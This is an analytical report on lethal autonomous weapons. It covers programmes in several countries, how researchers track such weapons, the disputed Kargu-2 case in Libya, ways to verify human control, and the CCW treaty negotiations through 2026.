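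To show that the United States and China are in an arms race, there must be evidence that each buys more because of the other. Supporters of the claim can argue that the United States is responding to China, even if clumsily or late, because lawmakers would not consider even $3 billion without a rival to worry about. That may be right, but outsiders know too little about Chinese purchases to test whether China buys more because of American purchases. If Congress does refuse most of the $53.6 billion, reliable Chinese figures for the following years would help test this.

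States could also compete over numbers without competing to remove people from decisions, and there is less evidence that they are doing the latter. Britain added a way for people to guide Brimstone, and DoDAAM's customers asked for a safeguard, though neither faced an enemy with faster machines at the time. Paul Scharre argued in 2021 that military spending on AI was too small to count as an arms race in the usual sense, but that competition could still push armies to cut corners on safety and human control. The 2027 budget requests weaken his first claim, if Congress funds them. The best support for his second is that Trump cited competitors' progress when he ordered the Pentagon to rewrite its directive, though it is still unknown whether the new rules will require less of commanders.

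### The programmes compared

The stages and sums are the latest dated ones given above, and company claims are marked.

| State and programme | Function that passes to the machine | Stage | Cost | Government on human control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States: DAWG | Cooperation between drones; target selection not specified in public | Tests and purchases | $225.9 million received for 2026; $54.6 billion requested for 2027 | "Appropriate levels of human judgment" |
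| United States: Collaborative Combat Aircraft | Flying alongside a crewed fighter | Flight tests | $2.58 billion requested for 2027 | People to oversee the use of weapons |
| China: swarms and uncrewed jets | Flying and coordination; target selection unknown | Demonstrations and displays; fielding unclear | No published figure | Would ban only a very narrow class of weapons |
| China: ASN-301 | Selecting radars, if it works like the Harpy | Displayed | No published figure | As above |
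| Turkey: Kargu-2 | Following a target; selecting one is disputed | In service; reported use in Libya | No reliable figure | Weapons may act within limits a person has authorised |
| Turkey: Kızılelma | Flying; share of target selection unclear | Tests, by the company's account | Company says it paid for development | As above |
| United Kingdom: Brimstone | Finding vehicles in an area, in its radar mode | In service and used, with a laser seeker added | Not comparable with the newer programmes | "Context-appropriate human involvement" |
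| South Korea: SGR-A1 | Watching and detecting; firing in an automatic mode, on some accounts | Border trials in 2010 | About $200,000 each, as reported | A person decides, according to the company in 2010 |
| India: swarm drones | Detecting and labelling targets | Delivery to units from 2022 | About $15 million for one reported order | People remain responsible; no detailed public policy |

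## How researchers and campaigners track autonomous weapons

Governments seldom publish what the software in their weapons does, and manufacturers seldom say which functions a customer has bought. Researchers and campaigners try to fill the gap by compiling databases from public sources. Diplomats, journalists and investors quote the totals, often without knowing what the compilers counted.

### From a brochure to a database entry

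A researcher first has to learn that a weapon exists. Budgets and tenders often give the earliest sign. A tender for a drone that keeps following its target after the radio link fails, for example, shows what an army wants, but not whether anyone can supply it. At arms fairs, companies hand out brochures for weapons that may never enter production. A patent shows only that someone has thought of a method. Wreckage is the best evidence of what an army has fielded, as with the Russian V2U drone. Even then, nobody can tell what the software did without recovering it from the drone's memory and working out how it behaves.

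In *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, Boulanin and Verbruggen (2017) describe the dataset they built for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). They used industry guides, newspapers, company websites, interviews, scientific articles and YouTube videos, and tried to find at least three independent sources for each system. This is hard because three articles may all repeat one press release. SIPRI had also traced government research projects in countries including the United States, India, Japan and Russia. These projects can reveal an interest in autonomy years before there is a weapon to list.

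The next step is to record which functions the machine performs. Boulanin and Verbruggen recorded functions in five areas (movement, targeting, intelligence, cooperation with other machines, and monitoring the machine's own condition) instead of classifying whole weapons as autonomous or non-autonomous. Labels are a poor guide to any of these functions. For example, most of the military systems reported to have "autonomous navigation" just followed a series of coordinates that a person had entered.

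A careful entry also separates what a weapon can do from how its crew used it. A brochure may establish the weapon's capabilities, but evidence of how it was used has to come from a log, a witness or an official inquiry.

Finally, the researcher should record how good the evidence is. SIPRI's dataset has a colour code for reliability and allows "unclear" as an answer. This makes the totals less tidy but more useful, because with only yes or no to choose from, researchers would have to record guesses as facts.

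### What the main databases count

As of April 2017, SIPRI's dataset contained 381 military systems with some autonomous function. Only 175 were weapons, while 195 were unarmed and 11 were unclear. In 154 systems, autonomy supported some part of targeting:

| Role of the software in targeting | Systems |
|---|---|
| Can attack without a person's direct involvement | 49 |
| Helps an operator, but may or may not also be able to attack by itself | 31 |
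| Helps an operator, who decides whether to attack | 50 |
| Finds targets for others, on a machine not known to be armed | 24 |

The dataset therefore contained between 49 and 80 weapons that could attack by themselves. Most of the 49 were defences against incoming projectiles. The British campaign group UNA-UK (2018) summarised the findings as "at least 381 autonomous systems developed for defence purposes", about eight times the number that could attack without direct human involvement. It did add that 175 were weapon systems, mostly remote-controlled drones.

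SIPRI did not intend the dataset to be complete. It focused on 12 large arms-producing countries, excluding Turkey. It also left out guided munitions because there were too many to map, so a British Brimstone missile searching for tanks would not have counted. The dataset is also old. Boulanin and Verbruggen reported that machine learning in weapons was still experimental and unlikely to appear in deployed systems soon. Two years later Rafael was advertising a bomb with learned target recognition, and by 2026 such software was routine on Ukrainian drones.

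The Dutch peace organisation PAX also published a survey of weapons, *Where to draw the line* (Slijper, 2017). Slijper chose examples to show a trend, and PAX paid outside arms specialists to check the technical basis. In 2019, for *Don't be evil?*, PAX asked whether each of 50 technology companies was developing relevant technology, worked on relevant military projects, and had promised not to contribute to lethal autonomous weapons. It rated 21 of them "high concern", including Amazon and Microsoft. A second company survey, *Slippery Slope*, gave 30 of 50 arms manufacturers the same rating. A company could receive this rating without selling any autonomous weapons. The ratings also go out of date. Google was among the seven technology companies PAX rated best, because it had promised in 2018 not to develop AI for weapons, but it dropped that promise in 2025.

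Watts and Bode took a narrower approach in their 2023 catalogue of loitering munitions, which supplied some of the details about the Harpy. They examined 24 munitions function by function. An earlier catalogue with Watts as its contact, *Automation and Autonomy in Air Defence Systems Catalogue* (2021), is openly available so that readers can report mistakes. This is sensible for work based on public sources, but the people best able to correct it are often forbidden to do so.

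Two campaigning organisations maintain online databases of weapons. Automated Decision Research, the research project of Stop Killer Robots, runs one and also monitors governments' positions. *Increasing autonomy in weapons systems* (Kayser, 2022), an early paper for the project, presented ten weapons chosen to show the variety of systems and the growth in their areas of operation, targets and numbers. The Future of Life Institute, an American organisation that campaigns on risks from AI, runs the other database, Autonomous Weapons Watch. The cover of the institute's *A Diplomat's Guide to Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2024) shows six machines from that site, including the Altius 600, whose maker says that an operator makes the final decision to attack, and the Arion-SMET, a South Korean ground vehicle that can carry supplies as well as a gun. A machine's inclusion in such a database is a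 good reason to ask how it selects targets, but is not evidence that it selects them without human involvement.

| Effort | What it covers | Method | Count or selection | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boulanin and Verbruggen (SIPRI) | Armed and unarmed systems, mainly from 12 countries | Several sources per system, graded for reliability | 381, of which 49 could attack by themselves | April 2017 |
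| PAX company surveys | Technology and arms companies | Ratings based on projects and policies | 21 of 50 and 30 of 50 rated "high concern" | 2019 |
| Watts and Bode | Loitering munitions | Function-by-function catalogue from public sources | 24 | 2023 |
| Automated Decision Research | Selected weapons; positions of states | Examples chosen to inform the debate; states' statements | Ten weapons in Kayser's paper; 129 states in favour of a treaty | 2022 for the paper; 2025 for the states |
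| Autonomous Weapons Watch | Selected weapons | Online entries for named machines | Six on the Future of Life Institute's cover | August 2024 |

These counts can't be added together or read as a trend. Some weapons appear in several databases, and compilers can count the Harpy, the Harpy NG and the Mini Harpy as one weapon or three. The difference between 49 and 24 doesn't show a decline, because the first figure consists mostly of defensive systems and the second covers only loitering munitions, some of which need an operator to pick the target.

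Counts of governments' positions have a similar problem. Human Rights Watch's *Stopping Killer Robots* (2020) reviewed the positions of 97 countries and found 30 that wanted a ban. By 2025, the monitor run by Automated Decision Research listed 129 states in favour of a legally binding instrument. Support has almost certainly grown, but the two figures are not directly comparable, because a state can support a treaty that regulates these weapons without wanting to ban them. Compilers also have to decide whether to count a government that has joined a regional statement but said nothing else.

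### The Kargu-2 in Libya

The most famous claim that an autonomous weapon hunted people concerns the Turkish Kargu-2 drone. In March 2020, forces of Libya's internationally recognised government, backed by Turkey, counterattacked the forces of the commander Khalifa Haftar. A year later, the UN panel monitoring the arms embargo on Libya wrote that retreating convoys were "hunted down and remotely engaged" by uncrewed combat aircraft "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2". It said the autonomous systems were "programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity between the operator and the munition".

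The passage is a few lines in a report of more than 500 pages, most of which concern other breaches of the embargo. The panel did not give the time, place or victim of any Kargu-2 strike. Because it wrote "or", a reader can't tell which convoys the Kargu-2 attacked, if it attacked any. "Remotely engaged" suggests an operator, but the next sentence suggests none was needed. The panel said the weapons had a "fire, forget and find" capability, so it seems to have meant more than a drone that finishes an attack on a target its operator chose. It did not publish its evidence for that description.

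In May 2021 New Scientist reported that drones might have attacked people autonomously for the first time, and some other outlets dropped the "might". Zachary Kallenborn, citing the manufacturer STM, wrote in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that the Kargu drone used machine learning to select and engage targets. The UN panel may have relied on STM's marketing too, in which case its report does not independently confirm the claim.

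STM's chief executive, Özgür Güleryüz, told Nikkei Asia in June 2021 that an operator has to push a button. A company has commercial reasons to advertise autonomy before a scandal and to play it down afterwards, so neither the earlier advertising nor this denial deserves much weight by itself. The denial is also ambiguous, because the operator might push the button to approve a particular target or to start a mode in which the drone looks for its own.

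| Question | Evidence | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Were there Kargu-2s in Libya? | The panel's job was to identify embargoed weapons, and it named the model | Very likely |
| Could the drone select its own targets in 2020? | The panel and STM's marketing suggest that it could; STM's chief executive says it could not | Disputed |
| Did crews use it that way? | The panel says the weapons were programmed to attack without a link, but published no log, video or testimony | Not established |
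| Did it kill anyone in such an attack? | The panel names no victim | Not established |

Investigators might settle the second question if they knew which software version crews used in March 2020. To settle the third, they would need ground station data or an operator's testimony. None of this information is public. The case is therefore weak evidence on whether a machine chose to kill people or a person directed every attack.

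### Where tracking fails

A software update can change whether a person or the weapon selects the target without changing anything visible. An army could buy a drone that needs human approval for each attack and later install software that doesn't, and photographs wouldn't show the difference. Updates are also becoming more frequent. *Responsible Procurement of Military Artificial Intelligence* (Goussac and Boulanin, 2026) describes contracts for "AI as a service", under which the supplier keeps updating the product, usually through a cloud platform. A database entry can then be out of date within weeks, and nobody outside the army would have any reason to check it.

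Sellers exaggerate, and researchers who depend on public sources can repeat their exaggerations. Boulanin and Verbruggen report that the SGR-A1, a South Korean sentry gun, could recognise raised arms as a sign of surrender, but they cite only one undated web page. This would be an important safeguard if it worked, but the claim does not show how often the gun recognised a surrender correctly.

Secrecy distorts comparisons between countries as well as individual entries. Boulanin and Verbruggen called American research on autonomy the "most visible", and public databases can include only what is visible. The United States publishes long budget documents and holds hearings in Congress, so many of its programmes appear in them, whereas a Chinese programme may appear only when someone photographs it at a parade. Differences between the two countries' entries may therefore reflect openness more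 than weapons.

Researchers and campaigners have the most difficulty finding out what a person did in a single strike. Suppose one operator studies a truck for ten minutes before approving an attack, another approves the software's suggestion in two seconds, and in a third case the drone attacks a truck by itself. The burnt truck would look the same in all three cases, and bystanders couldn't tell the attacks apart. Video from the drone may show a box around the target, but not whether a person or the software put it there.

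### Pressure through investors and buyers

Campaigners also use share registers, fund holdings and loan announcements to track which banks and pension funds finance the companies that make the weapons. An investor can ask what a company's products do, press it to adopt a policy, or sell its shares. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists an event called "Autonomous Weapons Systems: In Conversation with Investors", which Stop Killer Robots organised during the Geneva talks on 2 September 2026.

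Efforts to get investors to exclude autonomous weapons are modelled on the campaign against cluster munitions, in which PAX and others published lists of producers and the banks that financed them. The American company Textron stopped making cluster munitions in 2016, but it mainly blamed the difficulty of getting government approval for foreign sales, so it is hard to tell how much pressure from investors contributed. Those campaigners could use the definition in a treaty signed in 2008, whereas a fund that wants to exclude autonomous weapons has to choose its own. With a broad definition, it may have to drop the makers of automatic ship defences that hardly anyone objects to, but a company can respond to a narrow one by saying that all its products have an operator.

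Investor pressure also affects some companies much more than others. Baykar is privately owned and STM is linked to the Turkish state, so a Dutch pension fund has little influence over either. When a fund sells existing shares, another investor buys them, and the company loses no money directly. The sale hurts the company mainly if many other investors also sell, making new capital more expensive. This is unlikely while the Pentagon wants to spend so much more on drones.

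Governments have much more influence when they are the customer. Goussac and Boulanin argue that an army should turn its principles into requirements before it invites bids, because requirements are hard to add later. They want governments to publish what they expect of suppliers, including acceptable error rates, confidence thresholds, documentation and tests. The contract can then specify what the supplier must prove and who is accountable for failures. For example, an army that wants a person to approve every attack could require a drone that cannot strike without a recorded approval, and could require new tests after any update that affects this function.

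Such terms are only useful if the army can check that suppliers meet them. Goussac and Boulanin say that it needs its own experts or trusted outside evaluators, since it can't simply accept a supplier's assurances. They also warn that closer cooperation with industry, which many armies want for speed, could let companies shape what armies think they need. Their proposals are based on documents, interviews and a closed workshop, and they found it difficult to establish how governments carry out their existing commitments. There is no evidence yet that such contracts improve human control. Publishing the requirements would at least let outsiders compare a weapon with what its buyer asked for.

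Goussac presented the findings to diplomats in Geneva in March 2026. The argument may appeal to governments that dislike the idea of a treaty, because they can change their own contracts without anyone else's agreement, though they can also reverse those changes without it.

### Checking a rule on human control

If states agreed that a person must approve every target, an inspector could not verify compliance by looking at the weapons. Traditional arms control often relies on counting large objects such as missile launchers, but the same drone could be used with or without human approval of its targets.

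The most direct evidence would be a log of each attack. It could record the software version, the target profile, the permitted area, what the operator saw, and when she approved the target. Such a log could show, for example, that she had 20 seconds and a single image, though it couldn't prove that she thought about the decision.

An army could falsify its logs, of course. In 2013 the physicists Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed a partial solution in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*. It uses a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from a file that changes completely if anyone alters the file:

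1. The army records the attack and computes the hash of the record.
2. It sends only the hash to an international body and keeps the record secret.
3. If someone later questions the attack, the army shows the record to inspectors.
4. The inspectors compute the hash again. If it differs from the one on file, someone has changed the record.

A tamper-resistant log is hard to rewrite after a strike has killed the wrong people, but an army could still record false information or leave out an attack. To detect this, inspectors would need to compare the logs with the number of munitions the army had used, and perhaps with satellite images of the damage. If a drone loses its communications link before attacking, its log would have to end with the last human decision.

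Inspectors could check a random sample of the records. If an army made 1,000 strikes and ten had no human approval, a sample of 50 would have about a 40% chance of including at least one of the ten. To raise the chance to 95%, the inspectors would have to examine about 260 records, which is a lot of work but far less than watching every strike.

Rules that limit how long a weapon can operate or require a working abort link might be easier to verify than rules that require human approval or judgement. An engineer can measure how long a drone's battery lasts, test whether the drone disarms itself at the end of its mission, and check whether it has a radio that can receive an abort command. A drone that can fly for only 20 minutes can't search for longer than that, whatever its software does. However, a radio on board doesn't prove that anyone was monitoring the drone.

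Incident reports would help reveal errors that nobody outside the army sees. States could exchange summaries of failures and near misses, which the US Senate committee wants the Pentagon to record. Members of the treaty against anti-personnel mines already report each year on their stockpiles. But units that expect punishment will report less, so an army may have the most reports because it is the most honest.

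Armies have good reasons to resist most of this. An enemy who learned a weapon's target profile could build better decoys or disguise its vehicles. Records of an attack might expose a spy or reveal which signals an army can intercept. Companies also want to protect their software, and Goussac and Boulanin note that commercial concerns limit how transparent algorithms can be.

These objections are strongest against publishing the target profile or the code, and weaker against showing an inspector that a named officer approved a strike at a certain time. The Chemical Weapons Convention deals with a similar conflict through "managed access", which lets a factory cover equipment unrelated to the inspection. Armies could likewise black out parts of a log or delay its release until the information had lost its military value. A year's delay would probably make most target profiles useless to an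 enemy, given how quickly both sides in Ukraine change their equipment. Even so, few governments would open their records to foreigners during a war. A domestic inspector with a security clearance is more realistic, but the public would then have to trust the government's account of its own strikes, as it has with the unpublished investigation of the school in Minab.

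## Negotiations on an international treaty

Governments can rewrite their own rules on human control, as the Pentagon has orders to do with Directive 3000.09. A treaty would be harder to change. States have discussed one since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which they adopted in 1980 to restrict weapons that cause excessive suffering or strike indiscriminately. The convention is mostly a framework, and the limits are in protocols on subjects such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Each state decides which protocols to join. Most supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons want it to be another CCW protocol.

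### How the convention works

The CCW has 128 parties, which decide by consensus, so a proposal fails if one party objects. Russia could block a protocol even though it would have been free not to join. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) blames years of stalemate largely on states that used consensus to prevent progress. Defenders of the rule reply that it keeps the major military powers in the negotiations. The rule also gives the most reluctant delegation great influence in the last hours of a meeting, when everyone else has to choose between a weaker text and no text.

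Panama suggested a partial way around this in September 2026, according to an automatic United Nations transcript. Under Article 8 of the convention, a majority of the parties can demand a conference on a new protocol. Objecting states could not then prevent the talks, but they could probably still block the result, because Article 8 requires the conference to adopt a protocol in the same way as states adopted the convention, which was by consensus.

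Most supporters want a two-tier treaty that would prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest, but they disagree about which to prohibit. Germany would ban weapons that are completely beyond human control, according to *Verhandlungen über Killer-Roboter*, an article from the German technology site heise online, reposted by Head Topics. The ICRC would also ban unpredictable weapons and those that target people. If a sentry gun fires at intruders automatically but an officer can switch it off, the German proposal would probably regulate it and the ICRC's would probably ban it. Both would allow a Harpy, but limit where and for how long it may search.

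### From 2014 to 2023

The CCW's parties agreed in 2013 to hold an informal meeting of experts, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, and in 2016 set up a formal Group of Governmental Experts (GGE). The group agreed on 11 guiding principles in 2019, but at the 2021 review conference Russia, the United States and others resisted a binding agreement. Stern's *Internationale Gemeinschaft scheitert mit Ächtung sogenannter Killer-Roboter* reported that the conference sent the subject back to the experts, and that a campaigner called it a dead end. In November 2023 the parties told the group to formulate, by consensus, "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", which let diplomats discuss what a treaty might contain without agreeing to have one.

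### The experts' report of September 2026

The group met for 30 days over the next three years. Its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, kept revising the rolling text, and the group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. UNODA lists the report as CCW/GGE.1/2026/3. The chair and other delegates described its contents the following week at a meeting to prepare for the review conference.

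The report has five main parts. The first is a working characterisation of lethal autonomous weapon systems, which the group had never managed to agree on before. The second affirms that international humanitarian law applies to these weapons and lists related prohibitions. The third requires control and human judgment to ensure that the weapons are used lawfully, and the fourth sets out ways to reduce risk throughout a weapon's life, such as reducing bias. These measures rest on a requirement that people can understand how a weapon will be used and what effects to expect in different circumstances. The fifth affirms that people cannot transfer responsibility to a machine.

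None of this is binding. Turkey stated for the record that it understood even the word "must" in the report to describe only a state's existing duties.

The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), dated 18 December, shows what the group gave up to reach consensus. It was provisional, since its opening lines state that no part of it has consensus until the whole text does. The table compares it with the final report as delegates and Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) describe it.

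| Subject | Draft of December 2025 | Report of September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons whose effects users cannot anticipate and limit as the law requires | Prohibits their use | No such prohibition |
| Making, acquiring or transferring weapons that cannot be used lawfully | States "shall refrain", with an exception for training and countermeasures | Removed |
| Design and development | Must take the prohibitions and other requirements into account | References removed |
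| Changes a weapon makes to its own mission | No significant changes without human intervention | No such limit |
| Legal review after a modification | Expected if the change significantly affects targeting or effects | Removed |
| Ethics | Due regard for ethical considerations | Removed |
| Standard for people | "Context-appropriate human judgement and control" | "Control and human judgment" |
| Responsibility | People cannot transfer it to machines | Kept |

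Many states also complained that the report doesn't mention predictability, reliability or traceability. The December draft didn't mention them either, although Brazil said that every earlier draft had. Ireland more accurately traced them to the draft of 5 June 2026, so diplomats added these words and removed them within about nine months.

Suppose nobody can predict how a drone will behave in a crowded town. The December draft would have prohibited an army from using it there, but the first cut removed that prohibition. Under the final report, a lawyer has to reach the same conclusion from the general rule against indiscriminate attacks, and a government that wants to use the drone can dispute each step. Brazil considers the missing prohibition part of existing law. If that is right, the cut left the drone's legal status unchanged but made the rule against using it harder to cite.

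Human Rights Watch blames Russia and the United States, among others, for weakening the report. Austria spoke of "a few delegations" that demanded fundamental changes at the last minute. At least one cut had a more technical cause. According to the transcript published by the United Nations (2026), the chair said on 3 September that he had removed the paragraph on manufacture and transfer because some delegations rejected "shall" as sounding like a treaty, while "should" might have turned duties that states already have into recommendations. He left the subject for future negotiations, and the report does not address the risk of weapons being diverted to other users, which Armenia had wanted it to cover.

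Human Rights Watch also says that the report narrows the applicable law from all international law to humanitarian law. The chair, Brazil and Ireland instead spoke of "international law applicable in armed conflict". That phrase is probably a little broader than humanitarian law because, as Panama pointed out, some human rights law also applies during wars.

A post from the Lieber Institute argues that the report does little more than restate humanitarian law. The ICRC partly agrees: it welcomed the passages on judgment and accountability but said the report restates general rules where developers and soldiers need specific guidance. The United States defended the report as a real advance in explaining what control and human judgment mean and how they relate. Both views seem fair. States that could not agree for a decade on what they were discussing now have a common description of it, but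 a commander would learn little from the report about how long a weapon may search.

### Why the order of two words mattered

Delegations argued for much of the final week about the change from "human judgement and control" to "control and human judgment". In the transcript of that debate (United Nations, 2026), Israel objected that the old phrase, read as a single concept, suggested that someone must keep controlling a weapon while it operates. In its view, people can exercise judgment through a weapon's design, its settings, the planning of the mission and the decision to activate it. Britain added that human control is only one of the controls an army needs, because some are built into the weapon.

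Singapore raised a practical problem with a proposal to require that people remain able to act on their judgment throughout a weapon's operation. It said an air-defence system may have only seconds to stop an incoming missile, so nobody could intervene meaningfully.

The ICRC accepted part of this argument. It said the law does not necessarily require direct control over the weapon, but does require people to control its effects in a particular attack. The ICRC therefore insisted that limits on targets, area and duration be mandatory, whereas Canada wanted states to choose among them according to the circumstances.

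According to Italy, the adopted text allows people to exercise control "directly or indirectly". Bangladesh had warned during the debate that this could make human involvement remote or merely procedural. A crew that carefully programs a Harpy for a 20-minute search arguably has indirect control of its effects. It is much less clear that a crew has such control when it sends the munition out for nine hours, and the word "indirectly" does not distinguish between these cases.

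### The chair's reading, tested on a missile

Shortly before the group adopted the report, the chair put on record how he understood the phrase "is capable of" in the characterisation, according to the United Nations transcript. He said that it applies to everything that follows it, so the test is what a weapon can do, regardless of what its designers intended or what it mainly does. Some delegations had proposed a test based on purpose or primary function, but the group did not adopt it.

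The chair read the other phrase, "specific group of targets", much as the American definition does, to mean a group that people, rather than the weapon, have identified. The characterisation therefore covers a weapon that picks its targets from a class.

Britain's Brimstone missile is a good test because it can either search an area by radar or follow a laser spot to one vehicle.

| How the pilot uses the missile | Who determines the target | Covered, judged by this use alone? | Covered, judged by capability? |
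|---|---|---|---|
| Radar mode, against any tanks in an area | She sets the class and the missile picks the tank | Yes | Yes |
| Radar mode, against one column she has identified | She determines the group | No | Yes |
| Laser mode, against one vehicle | She picks the vehicle | No | Yes |

On the chair's reading, the missile is a lethal autonomous weapon system even while someone guides it with a laser, because it could also search by itself. The American directive classifies the missile differently because its classification depends partly on how the armed forces intend to use a weapon.

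The chair's test is harder to evade, because an army cannot exempt a missile by promising to use only its laser guidance. The characterisation also covers many weapons that people control closely, which is a drawback. However, the report does not ban the weapons it covers, and a pilot who guides the missile to a chosen vehicle should easily be able to show control and judgment.

Software updates make the term "capable" harder to apply. Suppose a drone needs approval for each attack, but its manufacturer has already written an update that removes this requirement. The drone cannot select targets until the update is installed. The chair's statement does not settle whether it is already "capable", and the report no longer includes an expectation of a new legal review after the update.

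States also disagree about how much weight his statement has. Colombia wants future work to build on it, and Ireland praised it. Turkey called the characterisation merely descriptive and stressed that states may revise it.

### What governments want, and why

Russia says that existing law fully applies to autonomous weapons and that nobody has given it a convincing reason for additional limits. It also expects the weapons to reduce harm in war. Russia accepts that human control matters but wants each state to decide what form it takes. Under that arrangement, Russia would decide whether its V2U drone, which apparently has no radio link to an operator, is under sufficient control.

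The United States prefers to explain existing law in more detail. In 2021 it said that a non-binding text would do much to clarify the law and encourage responsible behaviour. In 2025 it argued that "human judgment and control" was a new term that states understood differently, and not a legal requirement, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*. After the group adopted its report, the United States asked for a mandate of several years with more meetings, smaller groups on legal and technical questions, and voluntary exchanges about national practice. It wanted more time to discuss, among other subjects, when states should review modified weapons, since a provision on this had been cut from the report.

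Israel shares the preference for existing law and worries that broad references to international law would bring in obligations from other fields of law. Turkey, which builds and exports armed drones, opposes any binding treaty. It doesn't want the group's work to become the basis for one, or to oblige companies to share source code or training data. Turkey has not joined Additional Protocol I, and it fears that accepting the report's wording could look like an admission that the protocol's rules bind it anyway.

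China's position is the least clear. It supported the "continuous development of rules" within the CCW and a next mandate that everyone could accept, but did not say whether the rules should be binding. The ban it proposed in 2018 covered only a very narrow class of weapons.

Austria argues that without common rules each government will interpret the law for itself. Military manuals already differ on how sure an attacker must be of a target, which supports this concern. Austria also thinks that further talks that do not aim at a treaty will not resolve the remaining disputes, because states have had over ten years to settle them. Brazil wants a binding protocol and considers the CCW the best place to negotiate it, but not indefinitely.

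The ICRC told the September meeting that disagreements about its two proposed bans should be addressed in negotiations and were no reason to delay them. Its delegate stressed that the experts' old mandate was over.

The two camps disagree mainly about who should interpret the law, and less about whether it applies. A treaty would help Austria's case only if it were more specific than the law it clarifies, but the experts removed the more specific provisions to reach consensus.

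### Why the numbers of supporters differ

Reports on the talks give very different numbers of states in favour of a treaty, mainly because they count different states and different commitments.

| Number | States included | What they supported |
|---|---|---|
| 163 | UN members voting in a General Assembly committee, October 2026 | A resolution that calls for negotiating an instrument |
| 156 | UN members voting in the same committee, 2025 | A resolution on completing the elements "with a view to future negotiation" |
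| 129 | States on the list kept by Automated Decision Research, 2025 | A legally binding instrument |
| 76 | States that had declared their support by September 2026, including 70 CCW parties | Moving to negotiations on binding rules |

The Head Topics headline that 163 states want a ban is an overstatement. Voting for a General Assembly resolution commits a state to very little, and states outside the CCW can vote too. Some supporters may want negotiations but would be content with guidelines. Switzerland and Norway want a binding instrument but are open to combining it with non-binding measures.

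The smallest count, of states that said they were ready to start negotiations, is the most informative about the Geneva talks. It has grown quickly. Stop Killer Robots (2025) reported that 42 states had called for negotiations on the rolling text in September 2025. By August 2026 the campaign counted over 70, of which 66 were CCW parties (Stop Killer Robots (2026)), and four more parties joined within weeks. The resulting 70 of 128 CCW parties, about 55%, would be a majority in an ordinary vote, but under the consensus rule a single party can block negotiations.

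### The review conference of November 2026

The parties met in Geneva on 16 November for the review conference, held every five years. Human Rights Watch, Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots wanted them to give the experts one year to negotiate a protocol. The United States asked for five years, according to the heise report, and, like Russia and Israel, rejected binding rules.

Russia also objected to much of the rest of the agenda. In September it said that the conference should take up new subjects only if everyone already agreed to discuss them, and it opposed discussing gender or the use of explosive weapons in towns. In November, heise reported, it used the consensus rule to block nearly all of the conference's regular work. The parties therefore could not review how states were complying with the existing protocols on mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Izumi Nakamitsu,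 the UN's disarmament chief, said she was disappointed by this at a time when wars and civilian casualties were increasing.

The conference ended early on Saturday 21 November with a compromise. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that the group of experts has two years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal form, which could be a binding protocol. Some delegations had rejected the word "negotiate", so the mandate says "develop", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. The conference's president, Swiss ambassador Julien Thöni, said governments would decide on the legal form at the end of the two years.

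Nakamitsu and Thöni both called this a "significant achievement". The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity, and Stop Killer Robots called the mandate "watered-down". The mandate goes further than the one from 2023, which required only elements of an instrument, because the experts now have to write the instrument itself. The use of "develop" instead of "negotiate" may make little difference to daily work, since diplomats who trade concessions over each paragraph are negotiating in either case. But it will matter at the end, when a government that accepted only "develop" can say that it never agreed to negotiate a treaty.

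The decision about legal form will again require consensus. Unless the United States, Russia, Israel and Turkey all change their positions or stand aside, the most likely result in 2028 is a non-binding text. Germany told heise that it was ready to negotiate a binding protocol but could also support another mandate if it had consensus, so some of the treaty's supporters may accept a non-binding text.

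### A treaty without the main producers

States that want stricter rules could negotiate a treaty outside the CCW, as they did with anti-personnel mines. In 1996 the CCW's parties could agree only to restrict these mines. Canada then invited willing governments to negotiate a ban, and they completed the treaty in about a year. More than 160 states eventually joined. The United States, Russia and China never did, but the treaty still made the mines much less acceptable, and production and trade fell sharply.

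Such a treaty on autonomous weapons could include provisions the experts cut, such as a ban on unpredictable weapons, and perhaps also the ban on targeting people. It could also cover police forces, which is difficult under the CCW because that convention deals with armed conflict. The treaty might affect even states that refused to join, since members could decline to buy or sell the weapons, invest in their manufacturers, or host them at foreign bases on their territory.

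One objection to negotiating outside the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) is that the resulting treaty would not cover most of the weapons. The United States, Russia, China, Israel, Turkey, India, South Korea and the United Kingdom all build or buy them, and none called for a binding treaty when commenting on the experts' report in September. Several insisted on staying in the CCW, and India warned against parallel sets of rules. Singapore said that a treaty without the states most capable of developing and using these weapons would hardly be effective. Even South Africa, which wants negotiations, opposed moving them out of the CCW.

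The landmine ban is also a weaker precedent than it appears. A mine is a recognisable object, whereas the difference between a permitted and a prohibited drone may be a software setting that no outsider can see. Many armies had concluded that they could manage without anti-personnel mines, but the armies buying autonomous weapons expect to need more of them. Even the mine ban has lost members, as Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states withdrew in 2025 and 2026 because they feared a Russian attack.

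But keeping the negotiations in the CCW does not guarantee that the main producers will accept limits. They could block a protocol, weaken it until it no longer requires them to change anything, or decline to join it after other states have made concessions to them. Russia wants each state to choose its own form of control, and a text that allowed this would not restrain Russia even with Russia as a party.

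The UN General Assembly can include every member state in negotiations and adopt a treaty by vote, without consensus. It adopted the Arms Trade Treaty this way in 2013, after Iran, North Korea and Syria had blocked consensus. The votes for the 2026 resolution suggest that opening such talks is feasible. No single state could veto the treaty, but the major powers that produce these weapons could still refuse to join it.

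Treaty supporters would probably gain most by using the two years in Geneva while preparing an alternative. Reluctant governments have more reason to make concessions there if they might otherwise face a stricter treaty whose wording they had less say over. Waiting also has a drawback, because armies that have built their plans and factories around a weapon will be less willing to give it up in 2028. The experts' text can reasonably be judged by whether it contains at least one limit, such as a maximum search time or a ban on targeting people, that would require some army to change what it does. If it doesn't, the support of the main producers would be worth little.
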